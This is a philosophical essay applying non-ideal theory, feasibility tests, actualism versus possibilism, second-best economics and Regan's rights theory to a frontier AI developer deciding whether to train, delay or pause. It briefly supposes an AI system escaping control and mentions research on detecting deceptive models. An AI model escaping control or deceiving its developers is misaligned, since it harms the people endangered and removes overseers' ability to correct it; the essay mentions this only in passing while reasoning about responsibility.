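# Choosing among objectionable ways of developing and deploying AI when the right course is not on offer

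## What it means to choose when every option is objectionable

People who make decisions about AI sometimes believe that the decision they face should never have arisen. Philosophers study such choices in non-ideal theory, the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with how to act when others fail to do what they should, or when circumstances put the right arrangement out of reach.

The board of a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, might conclude that nobody should build a more capable system yet because nobody can show that it would be safe. The board might also expect rivals to build one within the year. The company could train the system anyway with whatever precautions it can manage, delay while its rivals go ahead, or leave the field, in which case many of its staff would presumably join those rivals.

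Training exposes people to a danger that they never agreed to and that the board itself thinks unjustified. Delaying may hand the lead to a company that takes fewer precautions. Leaving may do the same, and it also gives up whatever influence the developer had. It would be best for all the companies to hold off, but knowing this is of little use to a director who has a vote in only one of them.

### Ideal and non-ideal conditions

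The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) splits the theory of justice into ideal and non-ideal parts. The ideal part sets out the principles of a perfectly just society, on the assumption that everyone complies with them and circumstances are favourable. The non-ideal part covers what to do when either assumption fails. It includes punishment, just war, civil disobedience and the weighing of one institutional injustice against another. Rawls called these the pressing and urgent matters but left most of them aside, because he thought only ideal theory could give a systematic grasp of them.

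Later philosophers have disputed that order of work at length, arguing in part that anyone can see that abolishing slavery improves a society without knowing what a perfect one looks like. The board does not have to take sides, because it already has a view of what everyone should do. Its difficulty is choosing what to do when that course is not on offer.

The terms "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory" have also come to cover three contrasts that writers conflate. Valentini (2012) separated them in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*: full versus partial compliance, utopian versus realistic theory, and theory about the end state versus theory about the transition to it. For the board's purposes, conditions are ideal when everyone does what morality requires and nothing outside their control prevents it. They are non-ideal when some people fail to do what they should, or when scarcity, ignorance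 or weak institutions make the right arrangement unattainable. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has described its own environment as non-ideal.

Rawls treated those two sources of trouble as very different problems. Some restrictions on liberty, such as the lesser liberty of children, come from natural limits or historical accident, and the only task is to find a just way of living with the limit. Others respond to an injustice that somebody is committing, as when a state restrains sects that would suppress one another.

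On the board's view, the AI case is mostly one of non-compliance. If every company able to build the system did what the board thinks it should, nobody would build it and the board wouldn't face this choice. But circumstances also contribute. Nobody knows how dangerous the system would be, so a rival can go ahead in good faith; Rawls remarks that people who act unjustly are often convinced that they serve a higher cause. There is also no institution that could assure each company that the others had stopped.

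Rawls's distinction between problems of isolation and assurance helps in judging how much that missing institution explains. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners get one year each if both keep quiet and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is better for each whatever the other does, so both serve five years when they could have served one. Rawls calls this a problem of isolation, in which separate decisions, each rational given the others, produce a result that is worse for everyone. A problem of assurance arises when people are willing to do their share if others do theirs, but need proof that the others will. He adds that even just people would need enforcement in such cases. So companies that would all prefer to stop might race anyway. To the extent that this describes AI developers, inspection and penalties would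 do more good than moral pressure. How far it does depends on the motives of a small number of companies and governments, which a board will usually know less about than it would like.

One agent's expected failure can change what another agent ought to do without changing the first agent's duty, so it can matter to the board's own duty that the rivals are behaving badly. *Against Utopianism* (Enoch, 2018) uses the stock character Professor Procrastinate, whom a journal asks to review a paper. The professor ought to accept and deliver on time. He is likely to be late, but that does not release him, because people can't escape a duty by saying they won't fulfil it. Now suppose an assistant decides which requests he accepts. Knowing the professor is likely to be late, the assistant ought to decline.

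When an AI company's board decides whether to pause development, it may treat its rivals' plans as given. It may not argue that it has no duty to start a pause because it would never keep to one, since keeping to it is the board's own choice. A regulator, or an employee deciding whether to stay, may take the company's likely failure to keep to a pause as given.

Enoch allows one exception, which fits AI rather well. Some duties bind each party only if the others do their part. If one party announces that it will not do its share, the others may stop doing theirs, and its own duty may then lapse. A mutual pause could easily work this way, so a developer that declares it will train regardless may be helping to create the circumstances it cites as justification.

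His other case is harder to reconcile with Rawls. A bystander may stay on the shore while a lifeguard is on duty, but must swim out to a drowning person if she knows that the lifeguard will not. Enoch argues that she has this duty because the lifeguard will not jump in, and that it makes no difference that the lifeguard is doing wrong. This seems right for the immediate decision, since a rival's model is as dangerous when the rival is honestly mistaken as when it is reckless. But wrongdoing matters when considering remedies, because one can bargain with a rival, regulate it or hold it to account. A board that treats its competitors' conduct as a fixed circumstance may stop looking for ways to change it.

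### Condemned practices, duties and rights

A condemned practice is one that would be wrong under ideal conditions but is going on anyway, in better and worse versions. In an example from Rawls, city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree by treaty to keep them as slaves instead. Slavery is unjust, but this form of it may be less unjust than the killing it replaces.

Rawls's defence of the treaty is narrow. He assumes that every citizen runs the risk of capture, that the free citizens of roughly equal cities have accepted the arrangement, that the slavery is not hereditary, and that the masters do not treat the slaves too severely. He also expects an exchange of prisoners to replace the arrangement eventually. He judges it from the standpoint of those who end up with less liberty, and rules out the argument that the captors gain more than the captives lose. Only part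 of this defence applies to AI. If the danger is as wide as the board fears, everyone is at risk, including developers. But Rawls relied on the citizens' acceptance of the treaty, and the people exposed to the risks of AI have not accepted one.

A pro tanto duty always counts, but a stronger duty can outweigh it. If you miss lunch with a friend because you stopped to help at a car crash, your promise to be there still counted, which is why you owe the friend an explanation. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification. Smashing a car window to free a child from the heat only infringes the owner's property right, while smashing it to steal the radio also violates that right. With both words, a board can admit that it is acting against people's rights before anyone has settled whether it is justified.

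### Least bad, permitted, required

People arguing about AI development often conflate three questions: which option is least bad, whether the developer may take it, and whether it must. Three directors could agree that careful training by their own company is its least bad option, yet disagree on the other two questions. One holds that the company may not impose a grave risk on people without their consent, whatever its competitors do. Another thinks it may go ahead but is also free to leave. The third thinks it must go ahead, because it would be deserting its duty if it left. More evidence about rivals' safety practices wouldn't necessarily change any of their minds, because they already agree on which option is least bad.

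The step from "least bad" to "permitted" needs an argument. Rawls writes that an injustice is "tolerable only when it is necessary to avoid an even greater injustice". Because the injustice must be "necessary", comparing two bad options is not enough if a third was available. A city that could send its captives home cannot defend enslaving them by pointing out that it used to kill them. "Only when" states a minimum condition, so an injustice that averts a worse one may still be unacceptable, and even an acceptable one need not be a duty. Rawls concedes that he has put these convictions too strongly, so the sentence is better read as a demanding starting point than as a settled rule.

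In *Idealizing Morality*, Tessman agrees with the critics of ideal theory but objects to their usual alternative, which is to describe the bad conditions and then recommend the best feasible action. She argues that wrongdoing is sometimes unavoidable, and that a theory that offers only guidance for action hides this. A board that correctly ranks its options may still wrong someone by taking the least bad one.

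### The complaint that AI ethics was too ideal

Around 2020 some researchers argued that AI ethics had gone wrong by staying too close to ideal theory. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, examined research on fair machine learning, which studies programs that help decide matters such as hiring and parole. Researchers in the field typically defined a fair allocation, wrote a formula for how far a program's decisions depart from equal treatment of protected groups, and then tuned the program to be as useful as possible while keeping that departure small. Fazelpour and Lipton called this ideal theory on a small scale because it judges the actual world by its distance from a perfect one.

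They thought it inherited the problems of the large-scale version. A judge who refuses parole to everyone regardless of the case wrongs the defendants, yet satisfies a formula that compares groups. Shrinking the gap between groups can also be the wrong remedy. In a just society race would play no part in such decisions, but a rule against considering race today would block measures meant to undo past discrimination. Economists know the general form of this problem as the theory of second best. Such formulas also don't specify who should act when others neglect their responsibilities, which is close to the board's predicament.

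Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, asks why the field finds ideal theory so attractive. He attributes this partly to the field's mix of disciplines, whose members can easily agree that fairness is a virtue but not on what it requires in a given case. He also points out that the industry funds much of the work, and that scholars in the field are mostly fond of technology and rarely call for prohibiting it outside narrow uses. If he is right, the option of not building a system tends to be dropped before anyone has compared the options. Estrada writes from experience of the field and offers no count of papers, so this is more a plausible explanation than a finding. He also considered the field's turn away from superintelligence a sign of maturity, and neither paper focused on the choice to build ever more capable systems.

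More recently, Pattison (2025) reversed the earlier description in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, claiming that the way companies now shape the behaviour of language models is "overwhelmingly non-ideal in character". The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people (or other models) compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and engineers then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Nobody has to say what a perfectly just answer would be. Pattison adds that companies patch failures as they appear, write their policies largely as lists of harms to avoid, and describe their methods as provisional.

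This is a persuasive description of method, with exceptions that Pattison acknowledges, such as Anthropic's practice of training models on a written list of principles. But Pattison uses "non-ideal" to mean working without a blueprint of perfect justice, whereas Rawls used it for conditions in which people do not comply or circumstances are bad. A company can work without a blueprint and still not know how to respond to a reckless rival. Comparing pairs of answers also yields only rankings. An annotator who marks one answer as less harmful than another has not said whether the company should release the model, or should have trained it. Pattison's stronger claim, that success without an ideal shows that such methods are sufficient, depends on alignment continuing to improve.

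### Where the steps come from

The board also cannot look up how to proceed. In *A Non-Ideal Theory of Justice*, Arvan (2008) observed that philosophers had several accounts of a just society but no general account of how to reach one justly. He imagined two routes to the same just outcome. One imposed mild to moderate burdens over twenty years, and the other caused mass unemployment and poverty over five. Existing theories gave no way to determine which route was permissible, a gap that Rawls and Robert Nozick had both admitted, though they agreed on little else. Arvan proposed responding to injustice in whatever way would best satisfy the preferences people would have if they were rational, adequately informed, broadly moral and knew the correct theory of justice. He recognised that this raised further hard questions, and a board with a decision due this quarter could not apply it directly.

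The steps below therefore draw mainly on non-ideal theory, the theory of rights, the ethics of lesser evils and the logic of conditional duties. They are not an established protocol, and philosophers dispute every one of them.

The decision-maker lists the options, checks that each is real, and sorts them by the rights they infringe. She ranks the remaining options by how many people each harms and how badly it leaves the worst-off. The philosopher Tom Regan proposed two principles for this ranking. She then tests any claim that someone worse would take the objectionable option if she didn't. She waits until then to decide whether the less bad option is required, permitted or still forbidden. If she takes it, she attaches conditions and decides what she still owes the people it wrongs.

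## Drawing up the options and checking that they are real

A board that asks only whether to build the next system overlooks most of its options. It could delay the training run by three months or a year. It could train the system and use it only inside the company, or release it to a few vetted customers. It could publicly promise to pause if certain rivals also pause. It could keep its existing models in service and move researchers from making them more capable to making them safer. It could also sell the business or close it, which are very different because a buyer gets the staff, the chips and the trained models.

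These options endanger different people. Keeping a system in-house protects the public from misuse by customers, but thieves could still copy it and the company could still lose control of it. Selling ends the board's part in the practice but may not change the practice itself.

A coarse list can also produce the wrong answer even when everyone compares the options on it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) calls this the lumping problem. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, listed from best to worst. If he did not gamble, he would kill, so gambling is better than not gambling, even though going to work is better still. Or suppose directors are voting on whether to train a model, and they all know that if the vote fails, the founder will sell the company to its most reckless bidder. Training may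 well be better than not training, but nobody has compared it with a delay under the present owners. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) makes the general point that evaluating options is a separate issue from choosing which ones to evaluate.

A board can't split its options forever. A reasonable rule is to split an option whenever two ways of carrying it out would differ in whom they endanger, or how badly.

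### What nobody can do and what is only difficult

Somebody will probably say that an option on the list isn't realistic. They might mean that nobody could do it, that it would cost too much, or that it probably wouldn't work. Only the first is a reason to cross the option off.

*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, defines something as feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. It turns this definition into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The binary test rules out an action if it conflicts with a hard constraint, one the agent cannot overcome. The scalar test measures how likely the agent is to succeed if it tries, given the soft constraints, which make success less likely without preventing it.

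Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, adds some that hold only for a time, such as the absolute limit of a budget after counting everything one could beg, steal or borrow. Her soft constraints include the economy, institutions, culture and other people's motivation. She writes the scalar test as

SF(O) = P(O | max A),

so the feasibility of an outcome O is its probability given the best action anyone could take to produce it. An outcome passes the binary test if at least one available action gives it a probability above zero.

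Suppose a board is considering a six-month delay. If the company would run out of money in three months, and no loan or sale of assets could keep it going longer, the delay fails the binary test. If the company would lose customers and some senior researchers, the delay stays on the list with those losses noted beside it. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) makes the same distinction for a US senator who can vote for a health bill even though she would probably lose her seat by backing it.

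The scalar test matters more for a mutual pause. Suppose a developer offers to stop if five rivals do, and each rival has an 80% chance of accepting. If they decide independently, the chance that all five accept is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. These figures are invented, and real companies watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. But the example shows that a pause can be unlikely even when each company is likely to accept.

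A one-in-three chance is still far from zero. Lawford-Smith wants the binary test to be weak so that we don't dismiss a very good outcome unless we are fairly sure it is out of reach. Brennan and Southwood, whose definition appears in *Feasibility* (2016), set a higher bar and require a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". A board using that definition might discard the mutual pause before comparing it with anything. The weaker test seems safer for drawing up a list, because wrongly dropping an option may determine the final choice, whereas keeping one that turns out to be unrealistic only adds some discussion.

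Feasibility also depends on who is acting. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some procedure for coordinating its members. A fruit-pickers' union can pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they rot, but a crowd of the same size might not if most of its members refuse to help. The industry isn't an agent in this sense when it comes to a pause, because it has no body that could decide on one and carry it out. The board can therefore list only what the company itself could do, such as proposing such a body or offering to join it.

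Some options take time to create. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class and learn it. Similarly, a developer that cannot check whether its rivals have paused could fund research into how to check. Funding that research belongs on the list of options even though it will not solve the problem this quarter.

Finally, actions that are feasible one at a time may not be feasible together, as Hamlin emphasises. A company might be able to move half its researchers to safety work or keep to its release schedule, but not both. The philosopher David Wiens concluded that one should assess whole bundles of goals against the available resources. Silva replies that he would then have to check whether he could cook all his favourite dishes before deciding whether he could bake a cake on Sunday. He would test each goal alone, and test combinations only when someone has to decide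 what to do all things considered. A board has to make that decision, so it needs both tests. Otherwise it may approve a plan that it can't carry out as a whole, even though each part is feasible.

### When the chooser expects to fail

Like Enoch, Lawford-Smith doesn't accept choosers' own unwillingness as an excuse, so she doesn't count it as a constraint. This rule is harder to apply when choosers have good evidence that they will fail.

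Enoch's verdict that Professor Procrastinate ought to accept and deliver is one side of a long dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a graduate student needs comments before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes them, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student asks someone else and gets a second-rate one. If she accepts but doesn't write them, which is what would happen if she accepted, the student gets no job.

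Actualists compare what would in fact follow from each choice, so they hold that she ought to decline. Possibilists hold that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course she could follow from start to finish. Both agree that she is able to write the comments, but they disagree about whether her expected failure to do so affects her duty now.

A developer might say it could not keep a promise to stop training if its tests revealed a dangerous capability. The best course is to promise and then stop. The next best is to make no promise, so that regulators know to arrange something else. The worst is to promise, let regulators rely on it, and keep training after the tests reveal the capability. If the developer is right about itself, it should not promise according to actualism, whereas according to possibilism it should promise and keep its word.

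Each answer has an awkward consequence. A developer that made the promise possibilists recommend would, by its own prediction, then fail to stop, which is the worst result. Possibilists reply that it also has a conditional duty: given that it won't stop, it ought not to promise. Actualism makes it too easy to escape a duty by having a bad character. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who could refrain from killing anyone, but who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today. A developer could argue in the same way that it must train a moderately dangerous model now, because if it waited it would panic and train a more dangerous one.

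Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), were less lenient than this suggests. They held that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, so the reason for saying no would disappear. The same reasoning applies to the developer's duty to promise and stop.

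According to securitism, the middle view, a course of action is a real option only if the agent can secure it now. If the professor would write the comments if she firmly resolved today to do so, then accepting and writing them is a real option for her. If she would fail to write them whatever she resolved, she should treat that failure as a fact and decline.

This view is probably the most useful for a board, because instead of concluding "we could not keep the promise", the board can investigate what would make the company keep it. The company could sign a contract that lets an outside body halt the run, or ask a regulator to make stopping a condition of its licence. If one of these arrangements would hold, the promise stays on the list together with the arrangement. If none would, the board should make no promise and say so publicly. If the company has already withdrawn one pledge to pause,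 that is some evidence that its word alone is not enough. The company has more control over its future than the professor does in that it can rewrite its own rules, but less in that its future directors may be different people.

The dispute is still open. On another position, hybridism, an agent has both a moral duty to do the best she can and a practical "ought" that allows for her shortcomings. The philosopher Travis Timmerman, who defends it, accepts that someone may be required, in the practical sense, to do a wrong act now to stop herself from doing a worse one later. On this view, the developer that refuses to promise may be choosing sensibly and still doing wrong.

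### True premises that the speaker may not cite

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen identified a related problem with arguments whose premises are true. In lectures in 1991, he imagined a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, and that they won't get their child back unless they pay, so they should pay. A family friend could offer the same argument as honest advice. The kidnapper can't decently offer it, because he makes the second premise true and could make it false by letting the child go.

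Cohen was criticizing an argument for Britain's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut argued that high earners would work harder and the poor would benefit. If high earners make this argument to the poor, the poor can ask them why they won't work as hard at the old rate.

AI companies that cite a race can be asked the same question. A developer might argue that powerful AI should be in careful hands, that careless rivals will build it first unless the developer trains its next model, and that it should therefore train that model. A civil servant could make this argument to a minister without embarrassment, but when the developer makes it, listeners may ask how much its rivals are hurrying because the developer is.

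A developer can reply that no single company causes the race. A kidnapper can end the ordeal by releasing the child, but one developer can't end the race by stopping, because the others would carry on. This is a good reply from a small company that the others barely notice. It is weaker from the leader, whose releases may determine everyone else's timetable, and it is no use to the leading companies when they lobby a legislature together, because together they make up the race. Even a small company can cite only the part of the race that would continue without it, and it needs separate evidence that a rival would really take its place.

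The premise can still be true. The parents may still have to pay, and a regulator still has to plan for the race, whoever describes it. Cohen's argument gives the board a way to check its own reasoning. If the board cites the race, it should be able to tell the people it endangers why it doesn't slow its own part in the race. If it has no answer, slowing down is an option it has left off the list.

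### Why the nearest thing to the ideal may not be the best

Among the real options, the one that looks most like what everyone should be doing is not always the best. The theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, explains why.

In a perfectly efficient economy, certain conditions would hold, such as that firms compete and that polluters pay for the damage they do. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, the best arrangement still available will generally depart from some of the others too, because the case for each condition depends on the rest holding.

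For example, in an invented market, buyers will pay about $100 for the first tonne of a chemical and a dollar less for each further tonne. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $40 of damage to people living downstream. A tonne is therefore worth making only if buyers value it above $60, so the ideal output is 40 tonnes. The net benefit below is what buyers would pay, minus the production costs and the damage.

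| | Polluters pay for the damage | Polluters do not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 40 tonnes, net benefit $800 | 80 tonnes, net benefit $0 |
| One firm has a monopoly | 20 tonnes, net benefit $600 | 40 tonnes, net benefit $800 |

If polluters don't pay, competing firms keep producing until the price falls to $20, and the damage cancels the entire gain. A monopolist produces less in order to keep the price up, which happens to limit the damage. So a government that can't make polluters pay would wipe out $800 of benefit by breaking up the monopoly, even though the market would then meet one more of the ideal conditions. I chose numbers that make the monopoly exactly as good as the ideal, which would be a coincidence in a real market.

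Publishing AI research openly has a similar structure. In the ideal case, developers train only systems they can show to be safe, and they all publish their findings. Outsiders can then check the companies' claims, safety methods spread quickly, and nobody uses the results to rush ahead. If some developers stop restraining themselves, a paper on a cheaper way to train powerful models still helps outsiders, but it also helps a reckless company train sooner. A developer that publishes it is doing what an ideal developer would do, but may be adding to the danger.

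The theory shows only that publishing may not be the best option, not that secrecy is better. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, and rivals who can't see what a company has may assume the worst and speed up. Secrecy is also profitable, so a company has a motive to overrate the argument for it. Here too, a more detailed list of options helps. The developer could publish a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in models, show its training methods only to a regulator, and estimate separately how much danger each disclosure would add or remove. It won't always be clear what is safe to publish, since some safety research also makes models more capable.

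The same caution applies to a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops training without a promise that others will. Of the options on the board's list, it most resembles the ideal, in which nobody trains, but that is not evidence that it is the best option or that it is naive. Resemblance is not a safe way to rank options, so the board has to compare them by the things that made the ideal worth wanting, such as how many people are in danger and whether anyone has violated their rights.

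### Signs of a rigged list

A false dilemma is an argument that presents only two options when there are more. In AI, the two options are often to lead the race or to surrender it to someone reckless. Critics of AI companies also present a false dilemma when they offer only an immediate halt or a catastrophe. When a board paper contains just two options and one is obviously intolerable, a director should ask for a third and an estimate of its cost.

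The status quo is often missing from the options as well. A paper may compare the proposed system with a rival's system but not with keeping the existing models in service and starting no new training run this quarter. If the status quo is dangerous or may not last, the paper should estimate how quickly things will get worse, because otherwise nobody can tell what the proposal would improve.

The most easily overlooked sign of an incomplete list is that it treats the company's own conduct as fixed. For example, a company might say that its launch date leaves no time for outside testing. If the company chose that date, it can move it, so the list should include a later launch with outside testing.

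## Sorting the options by the rights they infringe

If the board compared its real options only by how many people each would save and kill, it would ignore whether the people killed are the ones who benefit and whether anyone asked them. Suppose that releasing a system would speed up drug research enough to save a thousand lives, and that criminals would use it to kill a hundred other people who were never asked. Release would still come out ahead by 900 lives.

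Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, traces this arithmetic to the assumption that law and morality exist to maximize overall welfare. On that assumption, it doesn't matter who gains and who loses. On the rival view, morality concerns how people should treat one another, so the board has to ask what it would be doing to the hundred, and what could justify that, before it looks at the total.

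A rights theory makes this question more exact. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, define a moral right as a justified claim that imposes an obligation on somebody and ordinarily resists appeals to the common good. They allow some exceptions, such as quarantines and doctors reporting certain infectious diseases despite some loss of patient privacy. They don't accept an experiment that puts young children at high risk of death with no medical benefit to them, however much researchers would learn. Harming someone who has rights is never justified just because others would benefit more than that person is harmed; the benefit has to pass a higher threshold. They give no number for the threshold and admit that no simple procedure settles such conflicts.

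So consequences still count after the sorting, but the board first finds out how much each option would have to achieve.

### Regan's theory

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) argues that people should stop using animals for food and research, but his theory also covers humans. It applies to every "subject-of-a-life", an individual with beliefs, desires, memory, some sense of the future, and a life that can go well or badly for it. Regan holds that all such individuals have equal inherent value, which does not depend on how happy, talented or useful they are. He argues against utilitarianism, which on his reading values pleasure and satisfaction but not the individuals who feel them. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, compares the individual on that view to an empty bucket, useful only for what one can pour into it.

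*How to Help when It Hurts* (Abbate 2016) sets out two rights that Regan derives from inherent value. The right to respectful treatment is absolute, so no result can justify treating anyone as a mere resource for others. The right not to be harmed is pro tanto (Regan's term is "prima facie"). It can be overridden in self-defence or when some innocent individual will suffer harm whatever one does, but never merely because others would benefit. Regan's miniride and worse-off principles are for choices where harm to an innocent individual is unavoidable.

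A company that secretly gave schoolchildren a manipulative chatbot to measure how dependent they became would be treating them as a resource, and no finding could justify that. If a company's medical chatbot gives a few patients bad advice despite careful testing, the company infringes their right not to be harmed, but it may have a justification.

Abbate's example shows how far the distinction can depart from a count of harms. Sophia is a lion whose circus owners removed her claws and teeth. An animal sanctuary owes her care because people have wronged her, but she must eat meat and can't hunt. Abbate argues that the sanctuary must not buy meat from farms, because farming treats animals as renewable resources, but that it may shoot wild deer if Sophia needs the meat to live and would lose at least as much by dying as the deer would. A cow and a deer may each lose about as much by dying,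 yet only the cow's death is ruled out from the start. Many readers will find this distinction weak, since the deer also ends up as food. Accepting it means believing that how an agent regards its victims matters as well as what happens to them.

Regan's two principles assume that nobody is in the predicament because someone violated their rights, and he says that past violations affect how the principles apply. He also denies that anyone has a right to protection through "the continuation of an unjust practice". He was writing about animal farming, but if the board is right that nobody should be training more capable systems, it can't defend its next training run simply by listing the people it would protect.

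A careful company might count rights violations instead of lives, and argue that a small violation of its own would prevent larger ones by its rivals. This argument raises what philosophers call the paradox of deontology. In one example, a murderer is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop him is to kill an innocent bystander. Most people think killing the bystander would be wrong, but if rights matter because they protect people, it is hard to explain why one violation isn't better than five. *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* (Burri, 2014) builds on an answer from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which is that rights not only protect people from interference but also mark each person as someone with the final say over what others do to her. She would not have that say if it were permissible to kill her whenever doing so prevented more killings.

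Kamm thinks this status is good for us because it makes us morally important. Critics reply that we would also be important if it were permissible to do more to other people to save us, which would favour the five. Burri accepts this criticism and bases her own defence on people's capacity to live by their own plans. The rights she defends are stringent but not absolute, so a developer that wants to endanger some people to protect others would need an unusually strong case.

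### Harming, protecting and aiding

Most rights theorists rank the duty not to harm people above the duty to protect them from harm by others, and rank both above the duty to help people whose trouble nobody caused. Simmons (2009), in *Animals, Predators, the Right to Life, and the Duty to Save Lives*, gives a typical argument for ranking the duty not to harm first. If one person is drowning in one lake and ten in another, and you can reach only one lake, you should save the ten because that saves more lives. But saving more lives would not justify killing the one person to save the ten.

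Henry Shue gave the three duties their best-known form in *Basic Rights* (1980). He argued that every basic right requires people to avoid depriving others of what it protects, to protect them from being deprived by third parties, and to aid those who are deprived anyway. He listed these duties without intending to rank them. A right to physical security, he argued, is worth little without police and courts, so people who recognise only the duty to leave others alone haven't really recognised the right. The duty to protect also includes designing institutions that don't give anyone a strong incentive to violate rights. On this view, a regulator that punishes AI accidents but lets cautious companies lose their customers has done only part of its job.

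The ranking also applies only when the stakes are similar. Disconnecting a company's servers for an hour does some harm, but refusing to do it would be absurd if it would stop an attack on hospitals. The ranking is better understood as giving the duty not to harm extra weight rather than absolute priority. That weight depends on whether an option uses people or harms them as a side effect, whether they consented, and whether they stand to gain.

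The first of these came up in a dispute between Regan and Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher. Regan accepted that people in an overloaded lifeboat may throw a dog overboard to save human lives. Singer asked why researchers may not then experiment on a sick dog to save people with the same disease. Regan answered that nobody is in the lifeboat because of a rights violation, whereas bringing an animal into a laboratory for human benefit already violates its rights. A reader commenting on his preface pointed out that a dog and several humans might catch a disease by bad luck, just as they might end up in the same lifeboat, and then no earlier violation would separate the two cases.

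A better way to separate them is to ask whether the plan needs the victim. The passengers would be at least as well off if the dog had never come aboard, but the researchers need a dog. A developer can ask the same about the people it endangers. If thieves might steal its model and use it to attack a city, the developer's plan does not need the city's residents, so harm to them would be a side effect. But if it releases a model early so that the public will discover failures its testers missed, it needs people to run into those failures. It is then using them as test subjects and has to tell them so.

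Philosophers dispute how much this distinction matters. The victim dies in both cases, and a company can always describe the failures its customers find as a bonus. The distinction seems sound enough to strengthen an objection, but too easy to manipulate to be the only test.

Consent changes a duty more reliably. DeGrazia and Millum hold that a competent patient who freely accepts an operation after adequate disclosure waives her right not to be touched by the surgeon. A customer who accepts an AI product's known errors may do something similar, although clicking through terms of service is a weak form of consent. But he can waive only his own rights, not those of his neighbours if the product helps someone else make a weapon.

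Who gains also matters. In *Empty Cages*, Regan distinguishes research meant to benefit its subjects from research that harms them or puts them at risk to benefit others. Giving an experimental AI diagnosis to a patient whose doctors have run out of ideas resembles the first kind. Exposing a town to a possible accident so that a distant company can sell software is closer to the second.

### Jamieson's objection

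Regan may have underestimated our duty to help people. He held that justice requires us to assist victims of injustice, and that only moral agents, who can be responsible for what they do, can commit injustice. A wolf isn't a moral agent, so it doesn't violate the rights of the sheep it kills, and justice doesn't require anyone to save the sheep. Jamieson (1990), in *Rights, Justice, and Duties to Provide Assistance*, objected that the same reasoning applies when humans are in danger. A set of teaching notes, *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan’s Rights Theory*, gives the examples of an avalanche, a falling tree and a grizzly bear. None of them is a moral agent, but most people think we must warn or rescue someone in their path.

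One of Regan's two replies, as Abbate reports, was to recognise a general pro tanto duty of beneficence, a duty to do good for others even when justice doesn't demand it. This answers the charge that he would leave the hiker to die, but it doesn't give the hiker a claim of justice to rescue, which critics of Regan who follow Jamieson may still want.

Regan's other reply explained why we should rescue a child, but not a wild animal, from a predator. Wild animals can survive on their own, and we respect them by leaving them alone, whereas children depend on us. Simmons answers that most human adults are competent too, yet we ought to save them from predators. He thinks the real reason to leave wild prey alone is that stopping predators would starve them and wreck ecosystems. *Equality, Flourishing, and the Problem of Predation* also concludes that Regan's argument against rescuing prey fails,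 but offers another argument compatible with his view of rights. Ebert and Machan, in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012), go further and describe cases in which Regan's theory implies a duty not to help someone in danger.

The dispute affects two defences that AI companies often offer together: that they will cure diseases, and that they will protect the public from reckless rivals. Diseases are not moral agents, so on Regan's theory the first defence appeals only to beneficence. The second appeals to justice, because the rivals are violating people's rights, or would be. An AI system that escapes control may be no more responsible for its actions than a wolf, but the people who released it are responsible, so its victims can claim assistance as a matter of justice.

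Jamieson seems right that someone dying of a natural cause can have a strong claim to help. But the developer can't treat that claim as permission to endanger other people, because a stronger duty to aid doesn't remove the duty not to harm them. The duty to aid also has limits. Cullity notes that the view closest to common sense makes helping optional once it significantly reduces the helper's own welfare. This limit protects a person from having to give up her life to good causes, but it is a less convincing excuse for a company that keeps a safety technique secret to protect its market share.

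### Whether delaying a cure harms the sick

If a developer delays a system that would have found a cure, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. Supporters of faster development sometimes describe the delay as killing them. Whether that is fair depends on what the patients would have had without the developer.

DeGrazia and Millum define harm as making someone worse off than she would have been without the event or the agent's intervention. In their example, someone steals drugs that a patient was about to receive. The patient is no sicker than before, but the thief has harmed her because she is worse off than if he had left her alone. A developer that decides not to build a system that could help patients fails to aid them but doesn't harm them, because they are where they would have been if the developer had never existed. It would harm them if it bought a rival's working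 cure and kept it off the market.

A regulator that blocks the system is harder to classify. The patients would have had the cure if the regulator had not acted, so by this definition the regulator harms them. But suppose the drugs on their way to the patient had already been stolen from someone else who needed them. A police officer who stops the delivery makes the patient worse off without wronging her, because she had no claim to those drugs. Similarly, if the developer could produce the cure only by wrongfully endangering other people, the patients have no right to have it go ahead. But if the danger was small and the regulator acted on a rumour, they have a serious complaint.

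Regan complicates this a little by counting deprivation as harm even when it doesn't hurt, as when a child gets no education and never learns what she has missed. On this account, untreated patients lose something as serious as accident victims do, but that doesn't settle whether the developer deprived them of it.

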